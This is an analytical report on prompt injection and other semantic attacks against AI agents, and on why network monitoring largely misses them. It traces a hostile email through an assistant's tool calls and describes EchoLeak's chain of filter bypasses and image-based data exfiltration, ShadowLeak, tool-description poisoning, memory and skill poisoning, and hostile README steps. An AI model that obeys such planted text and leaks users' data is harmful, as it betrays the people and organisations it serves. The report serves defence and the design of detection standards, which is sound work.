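# Semantic attacks on AI agents: why network monitoring misses them and what a detection standard must cover

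## AI agents, prompt injection and network intrusion detection

A semantic attack on an AI agent works through the meaning of a text. An attacker plants instructions in an email, a web page or the description of a tool. The agent reads them while working for its user and follows them with tools it is already allowed to use. The attack needs no malformed data or malicious code, so network intrusion detection, which watches traffic for known attack patterns or unusual behaviour, finds little evidence of it. A standard for detecting these attacks therefore has to rely on evidence other than network traffic.

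### How an agent reads and acts

A language model takes in text and produces text. Without tools, it can explain how to send an email but cannot send one, so the user has to act as its hands, as Granados put it in *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (2026). An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can read data and take actions for a user.

An AI agent runs in a loop. Ordinary software sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model generates either an answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function, such as fetching a page or sending an email. The software runs the function, adds the result to the text, and passes the whole text back to the model for the next step. An agent that summarises the morning's mail might make one call to list the messages, a dozen to open them and one to save the summary. Only the software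 contacts the mail server, and it uses the user's credentials, so the server receives the same valid request whether the user or a stranger's email prompted it.

The model reads the developer's instructions, the user's request, the tool descriptions and every tool result as a single stream of text, called the context window.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. In the specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025), a host is the application the user runs, a client is a connector inside it, and a server is a service that supplies data or functions. Messages between clients and servers use JSON-RPC, a text format that one program uses to ask another to run something. The revision of 28 July 2026 removed sessions from the protocol. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), every request now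 carries its own protocol version and client capabilities, and a server that needs to link several calls passes an explicit handle as an ordinary tool argument. An observer who can read the messages therefore no longer has a protocol-level session identifier for grouping related calls.

### Why instructions and data run together

Older software has faced a similar problem and largely solved it. Programs query databases in a formal language called SQL. If a program builds its query by pasting in a visitor's text, the visitor can type SQL and the database will execute it. Willison (2022) explains in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* that the remedy is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the query and the visitor's text separately and the database engine never treats the text as a command.

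Language models have no counterpart to this. A model generates text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, and each prediction draws on everything in the window. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that inside the model there is neither data nor instruction, "only ever 'next token'". Developers can make a model less likely to follow planted text by training it to give priority to certain instructions, or by marking which parts of the window are data. In his view, these methods impose a distinction that the technology itself lacks, so prompt injection may never have a complete remedy as SQL injection does. He prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", after the security term for a privileged program that an outsider can trick into misusing its privileges.

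Willison at first hoped for an interface with separate slots for instructions and data. A reader pointed out that one OpenAI model already had both, and that injection through the data slot still worked. By April 2023 Willison thought the idea extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture. This argument is about guarantees; how often a well-trained model will follow a planted instruction has to be measured.

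### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that gets a model to follow an attacker's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker types the text into the model's input. In the best-known early example, Riley Goodside asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's language model, to translate a passage into French. The passage was an instruction to ignore that request and return a joke sentence, and GPT-3 returned the joke. It did so again after Goodside added a warning that the passage might contain such instructions.

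In indirect prompt injection, the attacker's text arrives in data that the model reads for someone else. David C gives the example of an applicant who adds hidden text to a CV, asking the recruiter's CV-scoring model to approve it for interview. The applicant has no access to the recruiter's system, and the recruiter sees an ordinary CV. If the model approves the candidate because of the hidden text, the injection has succeeded. When the model is an agent and carries out the attacker's task, this is usually called hijacking, and the damage depends on the agent's tools. A model that only scores CVs produces a wrong score, but one that can also send mail and open personnel files could do much more damage.

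The first reports of prompt injection date from 2022. Preamble, an AI security company, privately told OpenAI about the weakness on 3 May and published the correspondence on 22 September, in *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). Its researchers had already posted their findings on 5 September, in *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples* (Branch, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2022). Goodside posted his translation examples on 11 September, and a day later Willison proposed the name "prompt injection", by analogy with SQL injection. Three days after that, a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any mention of remote work, and users quickly got it to issue absurd threats. In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022)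 wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection and many other exploits but had no reliable defence against prompt injection. Later that year, Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, distinguished two aims, goal hijacking and prompt leaking (getting the model to reveal its hidden instructions), and showed that simple handmade inputs achieved both against GPT-3.

In these early cases the attacker addressed the model directly. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) instead placed instructions in material that an application would later retrieve. They tested this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion engines and test applications they built on GPT-4. Bing Chat's sidebar could read the page a user was viewing, and hidden text on that page steered the model. The team compared processing untrusted retrieved text to running arbitrary code. They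 also observed that an attacker may not need to script the attack in detail, since stating a goal could be enough for the model to work out the steps.

Their demonstrations showed that retrieved content can carry an attack, but they did not report how often such attacks succeed. Some of the attacks they described were still forecasts, including one in which an assistant reads hostile instructions in an email, looks up personal data and sends it out. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers disclosed in 2025, later showed that a comparable data theft was possible in a commercial product.

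### Where the term "semantic attack" comes from

The term "semantic attack" predates language models. In an October 2000 newsletter, the security writer Schneier (2000) divided network attacks into three waves, a scheme he credited to an essay by Martin Libicki on the future of warfare. Physical attacks hit computers, wires and electronics. Syntactic attacks exploit the operating logic of computers and networks, such as through a flaw in a program or protocol. Semantic attacks target "the way we, as humans, assign meaning to content".

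Schneier's example was a hoax on 25 August 2000, when the press release service Internet Wire received a forged email that appeared to come from the company Emulex. The email announced that Emulex's chief executive had resigned and that the company would restate its earnings. Internet Wire published the release without checking it, news services repeated it, and the share price fell from $113 to $43 before the hoax was exposed. The harm came entirely from what the message said. Although Schneier had human readers in mind, he expected the problem to be worse for computers, which accept a narrow range of inputs and cannot ask for corroboration as a person might. He noted that the investors who lost most in the Emulex hoax were those with preprogrammed sell orders.

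The phrase has the same sense when applied to AI agents, except that the text acts on a language model rather than a human reader. A semantic attack on an agent works through the meaning of a text, and prompt injection is the main example. A false press release that leads a trading agent to sell shares is also a semantic attack in Schneier's sense, but it is not prompt injection because it contains no instruction.

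Semantic and syntactic attacks can also overlap. In *Prompt Injection 2.0*, McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu (2025) describe hybrid attacks in which injected text causes a model to write a malicious script or database command, which then runs in a browser or database. Filters that inspect user input can miss the harmful code because it comes from the model, whose output the application trusts. All three work for Preamble, which has patented its own defences, and they concede that few studies have measured how often hybrids succeed outside the laboratory. The mechanism is still plausible, and it means that a semantic attack can end in an event that conventional tools can recognise.

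### What network intrusion detection can see

*Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, which Scarfone and Mell (2007) wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is still the standard account of these tools. NIST drafted a revision in 2012 but later retired the draft, so the 2007 edition remains current.

A network sensor is a device or program that reads the traffic passing a particular point. Organisations usually put sensors at the borders between networks, close to the firewall. An inline sensor sits in the path of the traffic and can block it. A passive sensor receives a copy, through a tap on the cable or a special port on a switch, and can do little more than report. Both kinds read only the traffic that crosses their point, so they miss anything that happens inside a single machine.

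One way sensors detect attacks is signature detection, which compares each piece of traffic with a list of patterns, called signatures, that correspond to known threats. This method works well against SQL injection. If a website looks up a customer by pasting the visitor's text into a query, a visitor who appends a condition that is always true, such as `1 = 1`, may get back every customer's record. Snort, a widely used detection program, has a rule named *SQL 1 = 1* that reports this string as a possible injection attempt. A broader Snort rule, *SQL url ending in comment characters*, searches web addresses for the double dash that opens a comment in SQL, and for commands such as SELECT and INSERT. Such rules are feasible because a database accepts only a narrow formal language, so the attacker has to use commands and punctuation that honest visitors seldom type into a web form.

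Even then, a small change can defeat the match. Scarfone and Mell give the example of a signature for an attachment named "freepics.exe", which fails if the attacker renames the file "freepics2.exe". Matching ordinary language is far harder, because a request to forward a document can be worded in any number of ways, most of which also occur in legitimate mail. For this reason, David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases.

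An anomaly detection system, by contrast, observes normal activity for some days or weeks, builds a profile of it, and raises an alarm when current activity departs from the profile. If web traffic usually takes 13% of the bandwidth at the network border during working hours, a much larger share is suspicious. This method can expose an attack that nobody has seen before, such as new malware that suddenly opens thousands of connections. It also flags harmless but rare events, such as a large file transfer that maintenance staff run once a month, and if an attacker increases activity slowly enough, the profile may come to include it. A hijacked agent that sends one extra email through the usual mail service barely changes any of these traffic measurements.

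Many products add stateful protocol analysis, which checks whether each exchange follows the rules of its protocol. It would flag a 1,000-character username where the protocol allows 20. Scarfone and Mell state that the method cannot detect attacks that stay within acceptable protocol behaviour. A hostile sentence in a well-formed email breaks no protocol rule, so the method would miss it.

Encryption removes most of the remaining evidence. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind addresses that begin with "https", encrypts the content of a connection between its two ends, so a sensor in between cannot read the page an agent fetched or the arguments of its tool call. The sensor can still see IP addresses, the timing and approximate volume of data, and often the server's name, which the current version, TLS 1.3, leaves readable at the start of a connection. An extension called Encrypted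 Client Hello, published as a specification in March 2026, hides that name too (RFC Editor, *RFC 9849 on TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, 2026). Unencrypted address lookups or a recognisable IP address may still reveal the destination (Rescorla, *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, 2025).

Organisations can recover the content by placing a sensor where the traffic is unencrypted, or by running detection software on the machine at either end. Scarfone and Mell recommend both. The hostile sentence can then be inspected, but a signature engine still has no fixed string to match it against.

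### Standards, guidance and law

A detection standard for semantic attacks would state what an organisation must record about its agents, which attacks its detectors must catch, how many false alarms they may raise, and how a tester can check the result. Such a standard differs from guidance and from law, though people often use these terms loosely.

A technical standard sets requirements precise enough for someone to verify that a product or organisation meets them. Standards bodies usually write standards by agreement among their participants, and compliance is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it. One example is the specification for Encrypted Client Hello from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's protocols. TS 104 223, from the European standards body ETSI, is more closely related to agents and sets baseline security requirements for AI models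 and systems.

Voluntary guidance explains and recommends practices but leaves the decision to its readers. Scarfone and Mell, for example, say that US federal agencies "should" choose sensors that combine several detection methods. Law binds people whether or not they agree, and a court or regulator can enforce it. The US Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002, for instance, required federal agencies to run security programmes and NIST to write standards and guidelines for them. A legislature can also make a voluntary standard mandatory by referring to it in a statute.

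A requirement has to be more precise than guidance. David C advises organisations to log enough information to identify suspicious activity, which is sensible guidance but would fail as a requirement, because two auditors could disagree about what is "enough". Network intrusion detection never fully solved this problem in its early decades. NIST's *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (2007) described the technology as essential to nearly every organisation's security, but also reported that the lack of a standard test method and test suites often made thorough hands-on testing infeasible.

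## Tracing an attack through each monitoring point

The example in this section is a company email assistant that reads mail, searches files and fetches web addresses. It runs on a company server and has the access rights of the employee using it. The mail and file servers are on the same internal network. An outside provider hosts the language model, which the assistant reaches over an encrypted connection.

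The company has five monitors. A filter checks incoming mail, a network sensor reads traffic at the border with the internet, and a proxy decrypts and inspects outgoing web traffic. Endpoint security software runs on the assistant's server, and the assistant logs its own work.

### One hostile email, step by step

An outsider sends an email about a supplier to an employee in purchasing. The email has no attachment or malicious code, but it includes instructions to look up the company's price agreement with the supplier and open a web address with the prices written into it. The mail filter finds nothing it recognises and delivers the message.

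The next morning the employee asks the assistant to summarise recent mail about the supplier. The assistant searches the mailbox, and the results include the hostile email because it mentions the supplier by name. The software adds the results to the context window and sends it to the model. If the injection works, the model responds with a tool call for a file search. The software runs the search with the employee's access rights and returns the price agreement to the model, which then generates a tool call to fetch the attacker's web address. The fetch delivers the prices because they are part of the requested address, which the attacker's server can record. The model then writes the summary, and the employee notices nothing unusual.

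The table shows what evidence each monitor has at each step, on the assumption that the assistant's log is complete.

| Step | Mail filter | Network sensor at the border | Decrypting proxy | Endpoint software | Agent's own log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email arrives | Sender, full text, links | Encrypted mail connection from an outside server | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Assistant retrieves the email | Nothing | Nothing (internal traffic) | Nothing | Assistant's process connects to the mail server | Employee's request, search terms, messages returned |
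| Model call | Nothing | Connection to the model provider, with time and size | Whole context window, as the software assembled it | Assistant's process connects to the provider | Text sent and reply received |
| Tool call: file search | Nothing | Nothing (internal traffic) | The call, in the model's reply; the file's text, in the next model call | Assistant's process connects to the file server | Tool, arguments, result |
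| Outgoing request | Nothing | Destination address, often the server's name, time and size | Full web address, including the prices | Assistant's process connects to the destination | Tool, full web address, result |

At every step, some monitor has useful evidence, but the evidence is scattered. The mail filter scans the hostile text but has no information about which tools the agent reading it will have, and the sensor records a connection to an unfamiliar server but not what prompted it. The log shows the employee's request, the email and both tool calls in order. That sequence makes the file search suspicious, because summarizing supplier mail does not require sending the price agreement to an unfamiliar server.

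The decrypting proxy comes closest to capturing what the log records. The file search never leaves the internal network, but the proxy can read the model's reply requesting the search and the file's contents in the next model call. However, the proxy receives this traffic as separate web requests, mixed with those of every other employee, and someone has to work out which ones belong to the same task.

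Endpoint software can identify the program behind a connection, which the sensor cannot. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, built a detector for unapproved agents on Windows computers, partly because an approved application and an unapproved script look the same on the network when they call the same model provider. They also found that a program's behaviour is not enough to identify an agent, because every agent has what they call a behavioural twin, the same program connected to a service unrelated to AI. On a small test bench, two rules that used only processes and connections flagged every twin, while their detector, which also checks the identity of the remote service, flagged none.

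Hijacking is harder to detect because identity no longer helps. A hijacked assistant is the same program, running under the same account and calling the same provider as before. In the example, the endpoint software could flag only the final destination as unusual, but an assistant that fetches web pages connects to new destinations all the time.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their organisation's mail, files and chats, had a flaw much like this one. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security, privately told Microsoft that a single email could make Copilot leak this material. The flaw is known as EchoLeak and is catalogued as CVE-2025-32711.

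Ravia (2025) described the attack for Aim Labs in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. The attack could expose anything in Copilot's context window, including the chat history, preloaded details such as the organisation's name, and whatever Copilot had fetched from the user's mailbox, stored files, internal sites and Teams chats. The attacker needed no account in the organisation. The victim only had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the attacker's email, without opening the email or clicking on anything. According to *Trust No AI* (2024), an attack using an earlier Copilot flaw, which Microsoft fixed in July 2024, also began with an email but required the user to click a link.

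EchoLeak got past several protections. Microsoft ran a classifier to stop injected instructions from reaching the model, but the email was worded as ordinary business instructions to its human recipient. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but its filter did not recognise every way of writing one. The attack used this gap to place an image in the answer, with the stolen data in the image's web address. Browsers load images automatically, but a browser rule limited the sites from which the page could load them. One permitted site was a Microsoft service that would fetch an outside address on request, and the data left through it. The attack could also make Copilot omit the hostile email from its cited sources.

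A customer's network monitors would have recorded little evidence of the attack. The email was plain text. Copilot retrieved it and called the model inside Microsoft's cloud, outside the customer's network, and the connection to the attacker's server also came from Microsoft. The only relevant traffic a customer's sensor could record was an employee's browser loading an image from a Microsoft address while displaying a Copilot answer. That request would have looked routine because the browsers of Microsoft 365 customers contact Microsoft constantly.

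A proxy that decrypted the browser's request to Microsoft could have read both the attacker's address and the stolen data. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) nevertheless lists monitoring of outgoing traffic among the defences that would fail. This assessment is theoretical, based on published accounts rather than experiments. It is convincing for a monitor that checks only the destination. A monitor that inspects full web addresses might have detected the attack, provided that the company decrypted its Microsoft traffic and looked for one address nested inside another. Ravia wrote that, to the best of Aim Labs' knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack, but this leaves open whether a customer could have found traces of it afterwards.

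Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and it was publicly disclosed on 11 June. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild and that customers did not need to do anything. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Reddy and Gujral mention that Copilot has since begun to strip certain links and embedded images from outside content. This fits the general policy that Microsoft (2025) set out in July. The company assumes that some injections will succeed and blocks known routes for leaking data outright, because detecting injections with certainty is still an open research problem.

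The EchoLeak attack sent one request from the employee's browser, but an attack on a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent sent none. Deep Research can read a linked mailbox and browse the web from OpenAI's servers. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an email with hidden instructions that made the agent find an employee's name and address in the mailbox and send them to an outside server. The final version worked every time in Radware's tests. The request came from OpenAI's cloud, so the customer's web gateway and endpoint software could not record it. Radware, which sells security products, reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. When a provider hosts the agent, the mail filter and the agent's log are the only monitoring points in the table that still have evidence of the attack, and the provider holds the log.

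### Why the traffic looks ordinary

Network monitoring misses these attacks for four separate reasons: the traffic is encrypted, its destinations are ordinary, the attacks have no stable wording, and the credentials are valid. A decrypting proxy fully removes only the encryption problem.

A decrypting proxy can read the encrypted traffic that passes through it, but ensuring that traffic passes through it takes some work. Every monitored machine has to trust the proxy's certificate, and some programs bypass proxies by using QUIC, a newer transport protocol. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had to block QUIC on the machines they monitored in *ShieldNet*.

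An assistant is supposed to contact its model provider, its mail server and the web, so an attack that uses these destinations is hard to detect from the destination alone. Decryption helps in some cases, such as EchoLeak, where it would have exposed a strange address behind a familiar domain name. But Microsoft also describes an application that can write to public code repositories. If an attacker gets that application to publish confidential data there, the destination and the full address both look normal, and only the published text is abnormal.

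Even after decryption, signatures have no fixed string to match because the attack's wording varies. A monitor that can read the text therefore needs a way to judge its meaning, such as a text classifier.

A hijacked assistant also acts with its user's credentials, which decryption doesn't change. Microsoft points out that if an attacker gets an assistant to email phishing links to the user's colleagues, the messages pass the standard checks for forged senders because they come from the user's account.

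*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) measured how much reading the content improves detection. Zavrak trained classifiers to separate attacked agent sessions from harmless ones and tested them on tasks absent from the training data. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked session gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Classifiers that used only metadata (tool names, response lengths and a numerical code for the arguments) reached about 0.64. Classifiers given the text of the arguments and responses scored above 0.89, and the best reached 0.975.

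The gap may be even wider for a network sensor, since TLS hides the tool names that Zavrak's metadata included. But his figures may overstate the value of content. In his main dataset, eight models produced the harmless sessions, but the attacks all targeted one model, so a classifier could have learned that model's writing habits along with the signs of an attack. Most of the attacks also altered tool inputs and outputs directly, and few resembled an instruction planted in an email.

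Yuan and colleagues got very good results from decrypted traffic, but against a different kind of attack. They hid malicious code in tools from 139 real MCP servers while leaving each tool's description and output unchanged. Their detector combined decrypted web requests with a record of the underlying packets. Its F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.995 out of a possible 1, and its false positive rate was 0.8%. Scanners and classifiers that read only the tools' descriptions, inputs and outputs missed almost all of these attacks.

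This works because the hidden code has to open connections that the tool has no reason to open. An injected instruction can succeed through the tool's normal connections, and Yuan and colleagues leave such attacks out of their scope. They observe that ordinary network intrusion detection cannot determine which tool opened a connection or whether the user intended it. Their packet records and decrypted requests help show what a tool did, but evidence of what the user intended has to come from elsewhere. Text monitoring and network monitoring therefore cover different attacks, and a company that adopts one still has a use for the other.

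### How much a network monitor can still detect

Encrypted traffic carries more information than one might expect, so calling semantic attacks invisible to network tools, as some accounts do, is too strong as a general statement about agents. *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)* (Vendrell Farreny, Jordà Roca and colleagues, 2026), for example, states that a malicious prompt travels "indistinguishably from a benign inquiry".

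An agent alternates between model calls and tool calls, and each kind of work has its own pattern of large and small transfers. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) found that timing and volume alone were enough to tell agent activities apart. Canale and Soulis report that the technique can identify which agent produced a stretch of traffic with an F1 score of 0.866. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) extends the method to groups of cooperating agents to try to infer their shared task from packet sizes, directions and timing. Most of this research treats the leakage as a threat to privacy, but a defender could use the same signals.

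Methods for detecting misuse from these signals vary widely in how well they work. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, recorded the traffic of 3,114 agent runs, 416 of which involved cybersecurity misuse, and tested 13 existing methods of traffic analysis on them. All 13 classified more than 90% of the test runs correctly, but the test set had 189 harmless runs and only 20 malicious ones, so a program that labelled every run harmless would also have scored 90%. Seven of the methods detected fewer than half of the malicious runs. One of the better ones detected 17 of the 20 and raised two false alarms.

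The results depended heavily on the kind of misuse. Four methods detected nearly all the runs in which an agent attacked a website, which involves scanning and repeated probing. They detected none of the runs in which an agent wrote malicious code or tried to escape its sandbox, because the traffic from those runs resembled normal programming. Some other methods did fairly well on all three, so the traffic contained some signal, but 20 malicious runs are too few to say how reliable it is.

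Two features of the experiment limit what it implies for the email assistant. Li and colleagues masked the IP addresses, which made detection harder than it would be for a real sensor that can see destinations. But the malicious runs were whole tasks set by a user, such as breaking into a test website. A hijacked assistant does its normal work and adds a file search and a web request, which is a much smaller change to detect in the traffic.

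The destination is probably the best network clue in the example. If no machine in the company has ever contacted the attacker's server, a sensor can flag the connection, and the alert gives an investigator a time and an address to look up in the assistant's log. This clue is weak if the assistant browses freely but much stronger if it normally contacts a dozen known services. Neither EchoLeak nor ShadowLeak would have produced such an alert at the customer's border. Network evidence of a semantic attack is often ambiguous, and it disappears when the attack runs inside a provider's cloud.

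### AI gateways and the Generative Application Firewall

An AI gateway is a proxy between an application and a language model provider. It can route requests, enforce usage limits, keep logs and inspect prompts. Microsoft announced one in 2025 as part of its Entra Internet Access service. Microsoft's *Verify Global Secure Access Readiness for AI Workloads* states that every AI-specific control in the service depends on inspecting TLS traffic, so the product is a decrypting proxy with additional analysis. Administrators also have to configure "conversation schemes", which Microsoft says mark where prompts and responses begin and end for each model platform. Without them, the inspection engine can read the decrypted text but cannot identify which parts are prompts.

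A gateway that finds the prompt may still not be able to tell what the user asked for. The email assistant sends the provider its whole context window, in which the employee's request sits among a dozen emails. Some applications label the parts, while others paste them together. An application may also rewrite the request before sending it, or store the conversation with the provider and send only the latest addition. In those cases the gateway can read the instruction to find the price agreement but can't compare it with the original request. With a hosted assistant such as Copilot, a gateway on the customer's network can read the employee's question, but the hostile email is added later, inside Microsoft's cloud.

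Vendrell Farreny and colleagues propose a more ambitious system, the Generative Application Firewall (GAF), which would bring a company's separate AI defences together at one enforcement point. They compare it to a web application firewall, which inspects requests to a website for attacks such as SQL injection. The GAF has five layers:

- The network layer limits the volume of requests and blocks abusive addresses.
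- The access layer checks who the user is and which tools they may use.
- The syntactic layer checks the structure of inputs and outputs.
- The semantic layer looks for prompts whose hostile intent is recognisable from the individual prompt alone.
- The context layer keeps the history of a session and looks for attacks that build up over several turns.

The proposal would also add semantics as layer 8 of the Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) model, the standard description of network communication as seven layers, from the physical cable at layer 1 to the application at layer 7. This is somewhat useful because it gives engineers a name for failures that come from meaning when every protocol has worked correctly.

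The proposed layer 8 does not give a monitor any new information. The proposal describes the layer's unit of data as "Data", the same as at layers 5 to 7, so a semantic monitor receives the same text as an application proxy at layer 7 and analyses it differently. Better analysis may well catch more attacks. But an email like the one in EchoLeak reads as a normal note between colleagues. To recognise it as suspicious, a monitor also needs information showing that the email came from outside and that the user never asked for what it requests. A layer that analyses each prompt in isolation lacks both pieces of information.

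The other layers could supply some of what is missing. The access layer has the user's identity, and the context layer stores earlier turns. In the proposal, the GAF also intercepts tool calls and filters tool output, where the hostile email would appear. An application proxy could also do all of this if someone connected it to the login system and gave it storage, so the GAF's main contribution is coordinating existing functions.

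How much evidence the GAF collects depends on where a company installs it. In front of the email assistant, it receives the employee's request in her own words but misses the mailbox search, the model call and the file search, which happen behind it. Between the assistant and its model and tools, it receives the email and the tool calls, but the request only in the form the assistant passes on. The proposal's third option, a small helper program beside each service, covers only that service's traffic. To compare what the employee asked for with what the assistant did, the company would probably need the GAF in at least two places, with an identifier that links the records of one task. The proposal mentions conversation identifiers in its logs but does not explain in detail how to link records from different places.

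The paper also reports no experiments. All seven authors work at NeuralTrust, which sells an AI gateway. Their five-star rating system awards a star for full coverage of each layer but sets no minimum detection rate. A standard that required "a semantic layer" would have the same weakness, because a vendor could comply by adding a classifier that reads one prompt at a time. A more useful standard would require a monitor, wherever it sits, to be able to link each tool call to the user's request and to the texts the model had read by that point.

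## Deciding which attacks the standard covers

A detection rate means little unless everyone counts the same events as attacks. The standard therefore has to list the routes hostile text can take to reach the model, and give a rule for deciding when text on one of those routes is an attack. The routes are fairly easy to list, but the rule is much harder to write because the same sentence can be a legitimate instruction in one task and an attack in another.

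### Routes of entry

Web pages and email are the easiest routes for an outsider. The supplier email in the previous section is one example. A shop's product page could also contain hidden text that gets a shopping agent to enter the user's home address in a form. Each new session starts with an empty context window, so neither attack carries over by itself. But the email stays in the mailbox, and the attack starts again whenever the assistant retrieves it.

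Documents can carry attacks in much the same way. A software project usually comes with a README, a file that explains how to install it, and an attacker can add an instruction to upload a private file. The influence on the model ends with the session, but the document remains, and other people's agents may read it.

Tool descriptions are a less obvious route for attacks, because users seldom see them in full. The model reads them in its context window, so whoever writes a description can use it to give the model instructions. The security company Invariant Labs disclosed this problem on 1 April 2025 in its *MCP Security Notification*, which called it "tool poisoning". In the company's best-known demonstration, an MCP server offered a tool for adding numbers. According to the security vendor PolicyLayer, the tool's description led the agent to hand over the user's private SSH key, which gives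 access to other machines, and a configuration file from the code editor Cursor. A monitor that checked only what tools return would have missed the hostile text, because it was in the description.

Willison described two variants. A server can offer a harmless tool, wait for the user to approve it and then change the description. A hostile server can also interfere with calls to a trusted server connected to the same agent. Invariant Labs combined these variants in a second demonstration that April, in which a server changed its tool's description after approval and got the agent to leak the user's WhatsApp messages through a separate, trusted server. PolicyLayer points out that poisoned descriptions affect every later session that uses the server.

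A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that explain to an agent how to do a particular kind of task. A skill for formatting expense reports might also tell the agent to copy each report to an outside address. This attack persists until someone removes the skill, and it is hard to detect because the skill consists of instructions that the user chose to install.

Many agents also store notes between sessions. A hostile web page could get the email assistant to save a false note that a supplier has changed its bank account, and weeks later the assistant might use that account when the employee asks it to prepare a payment. *OWASP ASI06* (2026), published by Vectorize, which sells memory software for agents, argues that this delay sets memory poisoning apart from ordinary prompt injection and that standard injection controls do not catch it. The second claim is too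 broad, because a filter that reads the web page could catch the text before the agent saves it. After that, the note looks like any other that the agent wrote.

Agents can pass an attack to one another in messages. A research agent might read a hostile page and include the planted request in its report to a purchasing agent, which then receives the request from a source it normally relies on. The attack ends with the shared task unless one of the agents saves the planted request. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a harder case, in which each agent receives a fragment that looks harmless and the hostile purpose appears only when the fragments are combined. They do not settle when an injection has occurred.

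Other lists divide the routes differently. Ganglani (2026), in *AI Agent Attack Surface Map and Security Checklist*, counts eight attack surfaces. The number matters little if the standard covers all text in the context window that neither the user nor the agent's developer wrote, and lists the routes only as examples. A closed list would be out of date as soon as agents gained a new source of text.

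### When following outside text is the task

A rule that an agent should take instructions only from its user would forbid much ordinary work. For example, someone who asks an agent to install a program "following the README" wants it to follow instructions written by a stranger.

Wang and colleagues call such work context-dependent because the agent has to use something it reads along the way to decide what to do next. They reviewed 78 papers, 37 on attacks and 41 on defences, and judged that 34 of the defences could not support these tasks because those defences let the agent take direction only from the user's original prompt. The five existing benchmarks they examined contained no such tasks, so a defence could score well on them by ignoring everything the agent read.

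To test this, they built a benchmark called AgentPI. It has 200 samples, with ten for each combination of five attack types and four settings (banking, travel, office work and workplace chat). Each attack type exploits a different kind of dependence on outside text:

- In action switching, the user names the next tool and planted text gets the agent to use another.
- In parameter manipulation, the agent uses the right tool with a false value. A user asks to split the cost of a team dinner, and a bogus correction in the transaction record changes the total.
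- In branch divergence, the user sets a condition, such as making a transfer only if the balance exceeds $5,000. The balance is $100, but text in a description field contradicts it.
- In reasoning corruption, the agent has to calculate or compare something, such as which client made the largest payment, and planted text supplies a false answer.
- In delegation exploitation, the user tells the agent to follow a particular text, and the attacker plants a further command there.

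Wang and colleagues tested eight defences on one model, GPT-4o-mini. Two that check the agent's actions, Progent and Melon, cut the success rates of action switching and delegation exploitation to nearly zero. They did much worse on the other three attack types, where the agent calls a permitted tool for a corrupted reason. Wang and colleagues report no significant improvement on those three, but they also give success rates below 50%, compared with more than 70% without a defence, which would be a real reduction. Progent also made the agent worse at harmless tasks, lowering its score to below 0.3 out of 1.

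GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and each attack type had only 40 samples, so these rates are a poor guide to current agents. The examples are more useful. A false balance can lead an agent to redirect money even though the data contains no order and the agent still follows the user's rule as it understands it. Wang and colleagues conclude that the usual account of prompt injection, in which the agent mistakes data for an instruction, is incomplete. Untrusted data can also become a trusted value in a tool call.

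Installation instructions raise the opposite problem, because the user wants the agent to follow them. In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 500 README files from different software projects, 100 for each of five programming languages, and made a harmless and a hostile version of each. The hostile versions contained plausible setup steps that sent private data elsewhere. The main target was Anthropic's computer-use agent running Claude Sonnet 3.7, with access to files, a terminal and the network. The researchers drew 200 files at random, repeated this three times and averaged the results. An attack counted as successful only if the private data reached an outside server, and success rates were as high as 85%.

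They also tested four other models in a simulation that measured whether each model called a function that would have leaked data. The rates ranged from 46% to 79%, but aren't comparable with the 85% because no data had to leave the machine in the simulation. All the models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may well behave differently.

With the hostile text in the README itself, the agent followed instructions to upload the file to an online storage application in six of seven trials, but followed instructions to email it in only one of seven. The loss to the user would have been the same either way. Seven trials per condition is very few, but the gap suggests that the agent was reacting more to familiar signs of danger than to the consequences of its action.

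People did no better at noticing the injected instructions. Kao and colleagues gave 15 participants three README files each and asked them to mark sentences that needed clarification, revision or removal. Nobody identified an injected instruction as suspicious. The participants were looking for unclear writing, so the result applies to casual reading and doesn't show how a security reviewer would do.

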